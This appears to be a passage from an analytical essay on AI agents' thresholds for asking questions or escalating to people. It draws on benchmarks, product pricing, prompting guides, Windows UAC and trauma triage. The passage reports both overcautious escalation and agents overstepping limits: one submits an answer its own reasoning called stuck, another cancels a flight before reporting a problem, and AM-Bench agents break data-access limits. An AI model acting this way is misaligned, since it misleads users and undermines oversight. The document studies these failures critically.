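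### What the rise in asking means

Later models asked for missing information much more often. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 requests, each missing a crucial fact. OpenAI's o3 model scored each reply out of ten, deducting four points if the reply's questions missed the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored under 10%. The newest models at the time (GPT-5 with and without extended reasoning, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored between 62% and 81%.

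This rise suggests that developers can overcome the bias. At least one has deliberately worked against it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that ratings bias models towards guessing unless a developer counteracts the effect.

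The scores do not show that the newer models ask the right amount, though. Every request in the test lacked something important, so a model that asked about everything would have done well. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that experienced users may prefer a useful guess to a delay. The test also covers a single exchange with a user who would see a poor guess at once, as with the analyst's chart. Unequal visibility should therefore cause little bias there.

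One result suggests that a model's tendency to ask can be fragile. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9%, far above other models of its generation. Its score fell with almost any addition to the request, such as an instruction to be a helpful assistant or a limit on reply length. Companies that build products on a model routinely add such instructions.

### Gaps that appear during the work

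An agent often discovers what it doesn't know only after it has started a task. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 software tasks and 150 database-query tasks. Each task contained three to five "blockers", gaps that the agent could not fill by searching or by a sensible guess. One task was to count "quick pit stops", but "quick" was not defined. Another was about schools in northern California but named southern ones. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguities and 22% were contradictions. Most became apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the databases and 11% when it had only the task description.

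The agent could put questions to a simulated colleague, who supplied the missing fact if the question matched a blocker and otherwise replied that it was irrelevant. Recall is the share of blockers the agent resolved by asking, and precision is the share of its questions that were relevant. The benchmark combines them as

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers and the agent resolves four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four of the 50 questions were relevant, so its precision is 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%, which would penalize asking about everything much less.

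Ask-F1 penalises both kinds of error, but not in proportion to the harm they do. Suppose a second agent asks one relevant question and leaves the other four blockers unresolved. Its precision is 100% and its recall 20%, for an Ask-F1 of 33%. If each question does 1 unit of harm and each unresolved blocker leads to an error that does 20, the first agent does 70 units of harm (50 from questions and 20 from an error) and the second does 81 (1 from its question and 80 from errors), even though the second has a much better score.

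| Model and type of task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
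| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's threshold for asking questions seems too high. Assuming each relevant question resolved one blocker, the model asked about 25 questions per 100 blockers in the database tasks, and 14 were useful. If an error is 20 times as bad as an interruption, a question is worth asking when it has at least a one-in-20 chance of preventing an error. The model therefore stopped asking too early, unless its next questions would have been far less useful than the ones it asked.

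Gemini 3.1 Pro had a different problem on the same tasks. By the same estimate, it asked about 166 questions for every 100 blockers. More than 100 of those questions were useless, and it still missed 41 of the blockers. Lowering its threshold for asking would produce more useless questions, and raising it would produce more errors, so this model mainly needs to get better at telling which gaps matter. In 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that Trinh and colleagues attribute to poor alignment, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

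The benchmark probably exaggerates how often agents fail in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and an agent that missed a single blocker could not pass. The simulated colleague also treated a reasonable question as irrelevant if it concerned a gap that wasn't on the benchmark's list, which lowered the measured precision.

Training can improve these results. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B, an open model, with 0.3 points for each relevant question and deducted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under those rules alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A further reward for the share of blockers found lowers that threshold to about 15% in a task with four blockers. Both precision and recall rose on tasks the model had not seen, and a model trained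 only on database tasks also improved on software tasks. Explicitly scoring each kind of mistake can evidently teach a model to ask better questions as well as more of them.

### Stopping when the task should go ahead

Every task in HiL-Bench requires questions, so the benchmark cannot show whether an agent would complete a clear task without asking any. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask questions on the other because of a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks in a pair correctly, so always acting and always stopping both score zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

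The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. The group included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These scores show that the models often cannot tell the two situations apart. An agent can also lose a pair by failing the task it should have completed, so the scores don't establish that the models lean towards acting.

Some agents did escalate, but too late. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure, an agent would cancel the first flight, find no suitable seat and only then report the problem, leaving the traveller with no flight. A log that only counts escalations would record this as a success.

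### Thresholds that err in both directions

Benchmarks of missing information test two abilities at once, recognising a risk and deciding what to do about it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated them by telling each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be. The model predicted a human decision taken from existing records, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. There were four kinds of decision: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would find a comment toxic, and which of two films someone would prefer.

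For each model, they fitted a line relating this accuracy to how often the model escalated. They took the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time as its implicit threshold. The table gives this threshold as a risk, and shows how many times worse than an escalation an error would have to be for the threshold to be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold (confidence) | Same threshold as a risk | Implied cost of an error |
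|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 47% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 44% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 19% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 15% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 9% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 8% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none | no finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none | no finite value |

The first two models acted alone when their odds of being right were little better than even. According to the fitted line, the last two would escalate more than half of their decisions even if they were certain to be right. Model size did not explain the differences, and neither did the developer, since OpenAI's two models were 38 points apart.

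Whether these models escalate too little depends on how much worse an error is than an escalation, which the basic version of the experiment did not state. If an error is four times as bad, a model should escalate when the risk of error exceeds 25%. By that standard, two of the eight models escalate too little and six too much. If an error is 20 times as bad, as in the refund example, the correct threshold is 5%, and six escalate too little and two too much. If all developers shared a strong pressure towards models deciding alone, the thresholds should have been more uniform. However, the experiment always offered escalation as an explicit choice. Nobody does that in ordinary work, and a model that escalates readily when offered the choice may rarely do so unprompted.

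The models showed a clearer tendency to overestimate their own accuracy. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju withheld the accuracy figure, they could infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Overconfidence raises a system's effective threshold for escalating, so on balance this favours silent decisions.

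On average, GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate of its own accuracy (80%) was close to its true accuracy (78%), but its errors on particular kinds of case ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. It would therefore escalate many easy loan decisions while letting doubtful comments through. Confidence and caution also varied independently across models. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest inferred estimate of its own accuracy, yet it was among the models that escalated most readily.

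The researchers then told models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation. Qwen3.5-9B chose the better option under this weighting 62% of the time without being told it and 64% when told. Letting the model reason at length without the weighting had no effect on how often it chose correctly, because its predictions improved but it also escalated less. With both the weighting and long reasoning, it chose correctly 79% of the time. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76% with the weighting alone, and to 87% with more reasoning as well.

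The fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B was still overconfident. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it generated its own, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of four, where the answer depends most on the exact figure, this overconfidence reduced its share of correct choices to between 48% and 68%. A model can learn the right threshold through training and still decide alone too often because it underestimates the risk.

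### When Claude Code stops

Anthropic studied 500,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code for real work, and found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks got harder, its questions also increased faster than users' interruptions.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that product features may affect the figures. A rising rate also doesn't show that the threshold for asking is right. If complex tasks contain five times as many decisions that deserve a question as simple ones, a model that asks only twice as often is missing a larger share of them.

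Not every stop was an escalation of a doubtful decision. Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to obtain passwords or other access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. Claude itself sorted the stops into these groups, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations.

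Users' reasons for interrupting suggest questions that the agent should have asked. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, so perhaps 2% to 3% of turns involved a gap or mistake that the user noticed first. The agent could not have foreseen some of these, but the estimate also leaves out every mistake that the user did not notice in time.

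Experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval more often, in over 40% of sessions by their 750th, compared with about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions. Anthropic argues that these users now watch the agent and intervene instead of approving each action. But the product asks for approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

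Data from a wider sample of Anthropic's customers fit the idea of a change in supervision less well. People appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic considers both figures upper limits. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so the agent's own questions matter most on complex tasks, where people are less involved.

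Anthropic concludes nearly the opposite from its data, that models could handle more autonomy than they are given. When its own staff used the agent, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is a fair argument that some supervision had become unnecessary. But Anthropic sells the agent, and the data concern software, where tests reveal many errors quickly.

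### The newest models

Several later benchmarks cover models released in 2026. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents questioned a simulated client before building software based on real freelance jobs. Afterwards, they answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 84.3% and Claude Opus 5 84.0%. These models can clearly find out what a client needs, but the scores don't measure whether they would choose to ask, because the instructions required them to clarify important details first.

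Models were much less willing to ask in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *AM-Bench* removed or blurred information in 48 computer tasks and tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools. The agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. The harness affected the rate more than the choice of model did, which suggests that product teams have more influence over clarifying questions than one might expect.

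The kind of missing information also mattered. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but only 3 points when the limits on what the agent could do were missing or unclear. An agent that doesn't know what is off limits can finish the job while breaking a rule, so it has less reason to ask than an agent that cannot finish because it has no goal.

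Other results suggest that the newer models still have trouble telling which questions matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on planning tasks, such as scheduling nurses' shifts, with some facts missing. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that would not. *CONTRA* (2026) tested Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenHands with the same underlying model, Qwen3.8-27B. They scored about 10% and 11% on a measure that, like Ask-F1, penalises both missed and needless questions. The method that *CONTRA* proposes scored higher, but still only 20%.

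Models also seem reluctant to ask when the benefit comes later. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested agents that could learn a user's rules in one session and use them in another. The ideal rate was 0.5 questions per session. Six of eight models asked at most 0.14, while two Gemini models asked 0.51 and 0.80. When the agents were made to ask in every session, seven of the models asked about one question per session, but they still discovered fewer than 16% of the rules. Correcting the threshold for asking would therefore have achieved little on its own.

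### Harm to people outside the conversation

Nearly all of these tests define an error as failing to give the user what they wanted. The loan decisions in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment affect applicants, for example, but the experiment counts an error only when the model disagrees with the lender. A model that perfectly copied a lender's unfair decisions would appear to have no need to escalate.

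*AM-Bench* comes closest to measuring harm beyond the user, because some of its rules protect information that the agent should not open. When Huang and colleagues left such limits out of the instructions, the agents completed 77.5% of the tasks but kept to the limits in only 4.7% of all runs. With full instructions, they kept to them in 98.7%. This gap does not measure under-escalation, because an agent cannot be expected to follow a rule it has never seen. But even when the instructions mentioned the limits and left their scope unclear, the agents kept to them in only 46.6% of runs.

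One side test suggests that models are more cautious when other people's lives are at stake. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked six models whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. When given the accuracy figure, each model escalated between 68% and 98% of these dilemmas. Even Qwen3.5-9B, which acted alone at 56% confidence elsewhere, escalated 68% of them, although its predictions were right 61% of the time. But these dilemmas describe the possible victims in the question. An assistant that reads a vague doctor's letter has to work out for itself that closing the file could leave the applicant without a flat for another year. None of these benchmarks tests whether it would refer her case to a panel.

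## Do product metrics and prices reward fewer interruptions?

A benchmark tests a model under fixed instructions, but a company can keep changing its product after release based on what it measures. If people notice interruptions more than silent errors, we would expect companies to remove interruptions in response to complaints and metrics that miss some of the errors. Intercom's prices for customer service, OpenAI's advice to developers and Microsoft's changes to Windows security prompts are documented well enough to test this prediction.

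### When a customer's silence counts as success

Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells an AI agent called Fin, which answers customers on behalf of an operator, such as the lamp shop, and can hand conversations to the operator's staff. Intercom charges the operator $0.99 when Fin resolves a conversation, at most once per conversation. A conversation counts as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that it was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution". For operators who use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, Fin's pricing page says this happens after 24 hours of silence from the customer.

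Suppose Fin wrongly tells the customer that her broken lamp is not covered, and she gives up. Intercom charges the shop for a resolution. Intercom acknowledges that it charges when a frustrated customer leaves, and advises operators to add rules that make Fin hand over when it detects frustration. On Intercom's own helpdesk, it charges even when the customer has asked for a person, if the operator has set Fin to collect information before the hand-off and the customer stops replying at that point.

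Intercom corrects for some of these errors by deducting the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. But it does not deduct the charge if the customer telephones instead. A member of Intercom's user forum asked about this in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), after finding nobody discussing it.

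The effect of the price on escalation is easy to work out. Let r be the risk that Fin's answer is wrong, and d the share of misled customers who ask for more help in the same conversation, whether at once or later. If Fin gets only one attempt, answering earns Intercom an average of

$0.99 × (1 − r × d).

An ordinary hand-off earns no fee. If r, the chance that an answer misleads the customer, is 40% and half of the misled customers come back, answering still earns $0.79 on average. Fin should therefore answer however high the risk is, if the fee is the only consideration.

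The fee also discourages clarifying questions, though less strongly. Intercom charges nothing if Fin asks a question and the customer never replies. If a reply always leads to a correct answer, asking earns more than guessing only when the share of customers who reply is above 1 − r × d. That threshold is 80% in the example and 95% at a 10% risk of error.

### The hand-offs that Intercom charges for

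Intercom now also charges $0.99 for a "Procedure handoff". A Procedure is a set of steps the operator writes for Fin. The shop could have Fin collect the order number and a photograph of the lamp, then pass the conversation to a colleague who decides on the refund. Intercom earns the full fee when Fin completes those steps, so it has no financial reason to prefer that Fin decide the refund itself.

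In the sales version of Fin, Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospective buyer meets the operator's criteria and books a call with the sales team. This is ten times the price of a resolution. A price can therefore reward escalation, provided somebody has defined that escalation as a success.

But operators plan these hand-offs in advance, so they depend little on whether Fin detects when it is uncertain. Intercom still earns nothing when Fin hands over because it can't answer, because the customer asks for a person or seems frustrated, or because one of the operator's general escalation rules applies. The new charge therefore weakens only the incentive against planned hand-offs.

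The new charge also leaves the main performance metric unchanged. That metric, Fin's resolution rate, is the share of conversations Fin resolves without human involvement. Fin's *Resolution Rate* gives an average of 76% across all customers. A team trying to increase that number gains nothing from a better Procedure handoff, because handoffs don't count as resolutions.

Fin's fee gives operators a weaker incentive in the opposite direction, toward escalation. If a member of staff costs $5 per conversation, letting Fin answer saves the operator $4.01 after the $0.99 fee, rather than the $5 it would save if Fin's answers were free. Operators also write many of the escalation rules.

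### How Intercom judged a new escalation model

The fee shows what Intercom gains from, but not how it sets the threshold. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes a model that Intercom trained to choose between handing over, offering to hand over and letting Fin answer. In a randomised comparison with the previous system, the new model raised the resolution rate, detected escalations half a second faster and cut the cost per resolution by about 3%.

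Yarullin's account gives fair evidence that the model got better at telling which cases to escalate, rather than just escalating less. Escalating less could by itself produce the first of these results, because some customers would leave after a wrong answer and their conversations would count as assumed resolutions. But the number of resolutions that customers confirmed also rose significantly, and adjusting the thresholds reduced false negatives, the cases in which Fin should have escalated but didn't.

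However, Yarullin does not report how many of Fin's answers were wrong. The model's accuracy of over 98% is only for its choice between the three options, and a customer can confirm an answer before discovering that it was false, as the shoppers did in Liang and colleagues' experiment. Intercom may well have checked the accuracy of Fin's answers elsewhere. Anthropic, which supplies models for Fin, quotes an Intercom scientist describing exhaustive tests of every change, and lists answer accuracy and customer satisfaction among the measures.

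Some operators have complained that the pricing rules penalise human help. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), a user from a company that makes photo equipment for museums and theme parks describes watching Fin send a stressed customer through a list of useless steps. If staff stepped in before the customer asked for a person, Intercom counted a resolution and charged for it. During a server outage, the user's company paid about a dollar for each customer it tried to warn early.

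According to the same user, Intercom wanted the rule to stop operators from avoiding the fee by interrupting correct answers. But the rule also gives operators a reason to let a customer struggle until she asks for help. A support engineer at Intercom agreed that operators should not be penalized for stepping in, yet the current terms still include the charge. The thread is only anecdotal evidence. Other members believed that Intercom did not charge in such cases, and satisfied operators have little reason to start a thread about billing.

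### OpenAI's advice on models that stop too often

OpenAI has no comparable fee for finishing a task without a question, but it does hear from developers whose agents stop. Its *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* lists "overly deferential" behaviour among the model's common problems and explains that, in agentic settings, "we often want the model to go off and 'just do things'". The guide provides instructions for developers to add to their own. These tell the model never to hand back to the user because of uncertainty, but to pick the most reasonable assumption, act on it and document it afterwards, since it "can always adjust later".

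An agent cannot always adjust later, and OpenAI recognises this in its *GPT-5 prompting guide*, which includes the same block but immediately advises developers to separate safe actions from unsafe ones and define when the model may hand back to the user. In a shopping application, the payment tools should have a lower uncertainty threshold for asking the user, and the search tool should have an extremely high one. In a coding application, the tool for deleting files should have a much lower threshold than the one for searching text. This good advice applies the rule c_e/c_w to one tool at a time.

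However, a developer can copy the block without the advice. The troubleshooting guide presents the block with no exception for payments or deletions. A developer who adds such an exception separately then has two conflicting instructions, one never to stop and one to stop before paying. The prompting guide warns that GPT-5 handles contradictory instructions badly.

The prompting guide also reports that Cursor, which makes a code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release. Cursor found that the model occasionally asked for clarification or next steps, which created "unnecessary friction" in long tasks. Cursor then told the model that users see its edits as proposed changes and can reject them, so it should make the edits instead of asking whether to go ahead with a plan.

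This delays the human check rather than removing it, which makes sense when the user can recognise a bad edit and undo it with a click. It works less well if reviewing the finished code takes much longer than reviewing the plan would have, because people may then accept the code unread. The guide does not report how many of the model's questions were unnecessary, or whether users accepted more faulty code after the change.

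OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts improved scores in a sample of internal coding tests by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by at least a third. It gives no similar figures for its advice on when agents should stop.

### Advice for the newest models

OpenAI has since become more selective in its advice on when a model should stop to ask. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends against words such as "never" for matters of judgement, including when to ask for clarification. Its sample instruction allows a question only when the missing information would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk. The suggested policy for GPT-5.6 requires confirmation before purchases, destructive actions, changes to outside systems and any material expansion of the task. The same guide warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can cause needless requests.

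OpenAI deliberately accepted more interruptions with GPT-6 Astra. *Using GPT-6* explains that the company designed the model to be more likely to ask when the user's input could materially change the result. This is evidence against the simple view that user annoyance makes each new model ask less. It also fits what Anthropic reports about training Claude to ask.

Yet most of the guide's advice on the subject is about making Astra ask less. One sample prompt tells the model not to introduce approval flows "due to hypothetical risk". All risk is hypothetical before an action, so a model that took this literally would have to ignore the probability that a good threshold depends on. But the rest of the prompt keeps the user's approval as the final step before the model deploys a change or publishes a site, and instructs the model to prepare the work first so that the user can judge something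 concrete.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* continues in this direction. Its prompts tell the model to "bias towards action" and to stop for clarification only in four situations:

- The scope of the task changes significantly.
- The model cannot proceed.
- The user needs to make a decision.
- The next action would be irreversible or destructive.

Unlike the GPT-5.6 policy, this list does not explicitly include purchases or changes to outside systems, though many of them would count as irreversible. The guide also describes a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The user then waits less for each question, so the right threshold for asking is lower. This is a better response to friction than asking less, because it reduces the delay as well as the annoyance.

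The exception for irreversible actions protects people less when the harm falls on a third party. If the housing association's assistant puts an applicant in a lower priority band, the caseworker can change the entry back in seconds, so the action looks reversible. But if another family has by then moved into the flat the applicant would have got, the applicant has lost it for good. A developer who thinks only of files and databases will not write a rule that covers this loss.

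### What happened to the prompts in Windows Vista

Companies were deciding how often software should interrupt people long before language models, and Windows is one example that spans several years. Before Windows Vista, most people used Windows with full administrative privileges, which meant that any program they ran, or any virus, could change the whole system.

Windows Vista added User Account Control, which ran programs with limited privileges by default. When a program needed more, Windows dimmed the screen and showed the owner an approval prompt.

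Users complained from the beginning, and Apple mocked the prompts in a television commercial (Torrens, 2008, *Microsoft Promises To Improve UAC in Windows 7*). In *User Account Control*, Fathi presents Microsoft's data and quotes a user who objected to being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". Fathi was the Microsoft vice president in charge of developing the core of the operating system.

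| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and tasks that caused prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |
| Microsoft components among the 50 most frequent sources of prompts | 17 | 29 |

The earlier figures come from Vista's first release or its first months, and the later ones from 2008, after a major update. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could give specific details about why a prompt had appeared, and some did not remember seeing one. Fathi worried that people were approving prompts out of habit.

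In January 2009, Microsoft announced in *User Account Control (UAC)* that the Windows 7 test version would, by default, still ask when a program tried to change the system, but no longer when the owner changed Windows settings. Owners could choose among four levels, from asking about every change to never asking. Microsoft said its customers wanted a better balance between control and the number of notifications.

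### A benefit that users did not see

The fall from 775,312 to 168,149, or 78%, was probably the most important effect of the prompts. Many programs had been requesting full privileges without needing them. Fathi attributes the fall to software makers rewriting their products, which they presumably did in part because their customers were tired of the prompts. His explanation for the smaller fall in sessions with prompts is less certain, because people also install less software as a computer ages.

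A program with fewer privileges can do less damage if it is faulty or an attacker takes it over. Everyone who used the rewritten programs gained from this, including people who had clicked "continue" without reading. But users couldn't see this benefit in a prompt, so complaints and satisfaction ratings would not have included it. As in Prendergast's model of officials, people complained about only one kind of error because they had no occasion to report the other.

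The rule for the escalation threshold leaves out this kind of benefit because it values a prompt only by the error it might prevent in the decision at hand. A prompt that every user approved could still have been worthwhile if it led the software maker to fix the program. Similarly, if an AI assistant keeps asking the shop's staff which of two return policies applies, the shop may eventually rewrite the policy.

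The prompts also put pressure on Microsoft, whose own components accounted for about 40% of them. Fathi promised deeper changes that would reduce those prompts. But the new default also stopped many of them by exempting changes to Windows settings, whether or not Microsoft had reduced the privileges that triggered them.

### Did anyone measure the effect on security?

Neither Microsoft post gives evidence about whether computers were safer with the prompts or less safe after the change. Fathi raises the question and answers that people who read each prompt have "the potential for a definite security benefit". The data cover how often prompts appeared, how often people approved them and how well people understood them, but not infections or how many of the refused requests were malicious.

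To judge whether prompts for changes to Windows settings were worthwhile, Microsoft would have needed to know what share of those changes were malicious. For a rough calculation, suppose a prompt takes the owner one second and cleaning up after an attack takes five hours, or 18,000 seconds. If owners refused every malicious request, the prompts would be worthwhile if more than one change in 18,000 was malicious. If they refused only one malicious request in ten, the threshold would be one in 1,800. Almost all such changes are surely harmless, but that alone does not show whether the malicious share was above the threshold.

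Two readers who commented on the announcement disagreed about this, and neither offered data. One warned that it would not be hard for a program to pass off its own action as the user's, so the exemption would also cover some malicious changes. The other hoped the new default would be "not annoying enough" to make people turn the prompts off altogether. If people often turned them off, fewer prompts could have made Windows safer.

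### The case that the interruptions were useless

A simpler explanation for much of this evidence is that the companies may have removed interruptions because most of them did no good. Someone who has just opened the control panel to change a setting gains nothing from being asked whether she meant to. People who downloaded a program in Vista often got a browser warning followed immediately by one from Windows. A prompt that only 13% of people can explain is a poor safeguard, and removing it may help people notice the prompts that matter.

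The same argument applies to the AI products. A customer who wants to know the shop's opening hours is better off getting an immediate answer than waiting for a person. A programmer who can reject an edit with one click may not want to approve the plan as well. In these cases, users' annoyance is a good guide to how much an interruption harms them, and a company that responds by interrupting less is setting the threshold for interruptions correctly.

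The companies also kept many of the most important interruptions, which they would have removed if their only aim had been to interrupt less. Fin still hands the conversation to a person when a customer asks for one, OpenAI tells developers to keep confirmations for destructive actions, and Windows 7 still asked before an unknown program could change the system.

However, unequal visibility would produce much of the same pattern, because people notice many of the errors that these stops prevent. Customers complain when they cannot reach a person, and users complain when their files disappear. Only Microsoft's choice clearly favours the innocent explanation, because the company kept the prompts that guard against malicious software, which often stays hidden. The two explanations differ most over errors that are serious but hard to notice, such as a plausible wrong answer about a customer's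 rights, and the companies have published almost nothing about those errors.

### Data that would separate the two explanations

The effect of escalating less depends on the error rate among decisions that a system used to escalate and now makes alone. Suppose a new version of Fin answers 1,000 conversations that it would previously have handed to staff, and that each hand-off does one unit of harm and each wrong answer does 20. If 3% of the answers are wrong, the change removes 1,000 units of harm and adds 600. If 12% are wrong, it adds 2,400. If half of the misled customers ask for more help, Intercom would count 985 resolutions in the first case and 940 in the second, so its resolution rate would rise in both.

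To tell these cases apart, an operator could audit a sample of the 1,000 conversations using the transcripts, its order history and its policies. A month later, it could also search its telephone and email records for the same customers. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* advises buyers to ask whether they can audit individual conversations counted as resolved.

For coding agents, OpenAI or a customer such as Cursor could run the same tasks with and without the instructions to persist. Reviewers who knew what each user wanted would count the needless questions the instructions prevented and the wrong assumptions they added, including those that affect other people. The growing use of auto-approval is not a substitute for this test, because people turn off annoying prompts whether or not they are useful.

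Microsoft could have run the cleanest comparison by randomly assigning the old and new defaults to customers who were already volunteering data from their computers, then counting infections over the following year.

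## When does visibility push towards more escalation instead?

Ratings and product metrics mostly record what users notice, but judges and journalists also assess AI companies. They hear about the one silent error that ended in disaster, and want to know why nobody stepped in, without ever hearing about the thousand needless questions that annoyed the lamp shop's customers. A company that fears lawsuits and headlines more than bad ratings could therefore make its AI system escalate too much.

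The formula with counted shares also allows for a bias towards escalation. Suppose a company learns of every error but notices only a quarter of the burden of escalating. Then v_e/v_w is 1/4, and a threshold that should be 5% falls to 1.25%. In the earlier refund example, this raises the true loss per decision by about 4%, whereas the same fourfold bias in the other direction raised it by 60%. Asking too often wastes at most 1 unit per decision, while a silent error loses 20. A bias towards escalation is therefore the safer mistake where escalating is a small burden and does not wear reviewers out, but some escalations, such as a report to the police, are a large burden.

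The direction of the bias depends on whose reactions reach the person who sets the threshold, as it did in Los Angeles when suspects' complaints began to count for more. In emergency medicine and drug regulation, two older fields, a missed danger can attract more attention than a needless precaution.

### Trauma triage

When an ambulance brings in someone from a car crash, hospital staff have to decide quickly whether to call the full trauma team. Over-triage means calling the team for a patient who turns out not to be severely injured, and under-triage means not calling it for one who is. Ambulance crews face the same choice when they decide whether to drive to a specialised trauma centre.

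The American College of Surgeons accepts far more over-triage than under-triage. According to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, a study of a Swiss trauma centre, the college's 2006 recommendations allowed 30–50% over-triage but only 5–10% under-triage. In 2014 it lowered the over-triage range to 25–35%. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme*, a Korean study, gives the current under-triage limit as 5%.

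This apparent bias towards escalation may be correct, since a missed internal injury can kill and a needless alert mostly wastes a team's time. We can't tell from the targets how much worse the surgeons consider a missed patient than a needless alert, because the two percentages can be shares of different groups. The Swiss study's case counts are more useful because they show how changes to the alarm criteria would have affected the patients the hospital saw over three years.

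| Change to the criteria | Needless alerts avoided | Extra severe injuries missed | Alerts avoided per extra miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the accident-type criterion for car and truck passengers | 257 | 8 | 32 |
| Call the team for reduced consciousness only below a score of 9, instead of 14 | 28 | 9 | 3 |

If a missed patient is 20 times as bad as a needless alert, the hospital should drop the accident criterion, because doing so prevents 257 units of harm and causes 160. It should keep the consciousness criterion as it is, because relaxing it prevents 28 units and causes 180. If a missed patient is 100 times as bad, neither change is worthwhile. A high rate of over-triage can therefore result from carefully weighing both errors, and does not by itself show that visible deaths have pushed the threshold too low.

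Staff at the hospital apparently called the team less readily than the guideline required, which complicates the objection further. The under-triage rate was 20%, but following the criteria exactly would have cut it to 4.6%. It would also have raised over-triage from 76% to about 87%. Perhaps the people who write guidelines think about missed patients, while the person on duty sees colleagues leave other work for false alarms. The study does not test this explanation, and haste or incomplete information could explain the gap just as well.

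Other hospitals can also escalate too few patients, even though their profession openly prefers to escalate too many. The Korean study cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1% to 71.9%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* concludes that no inclusive trauma system (one that involves all the hospitals in a region) keeps under-triage within the recommended limits without excessive over-triage.

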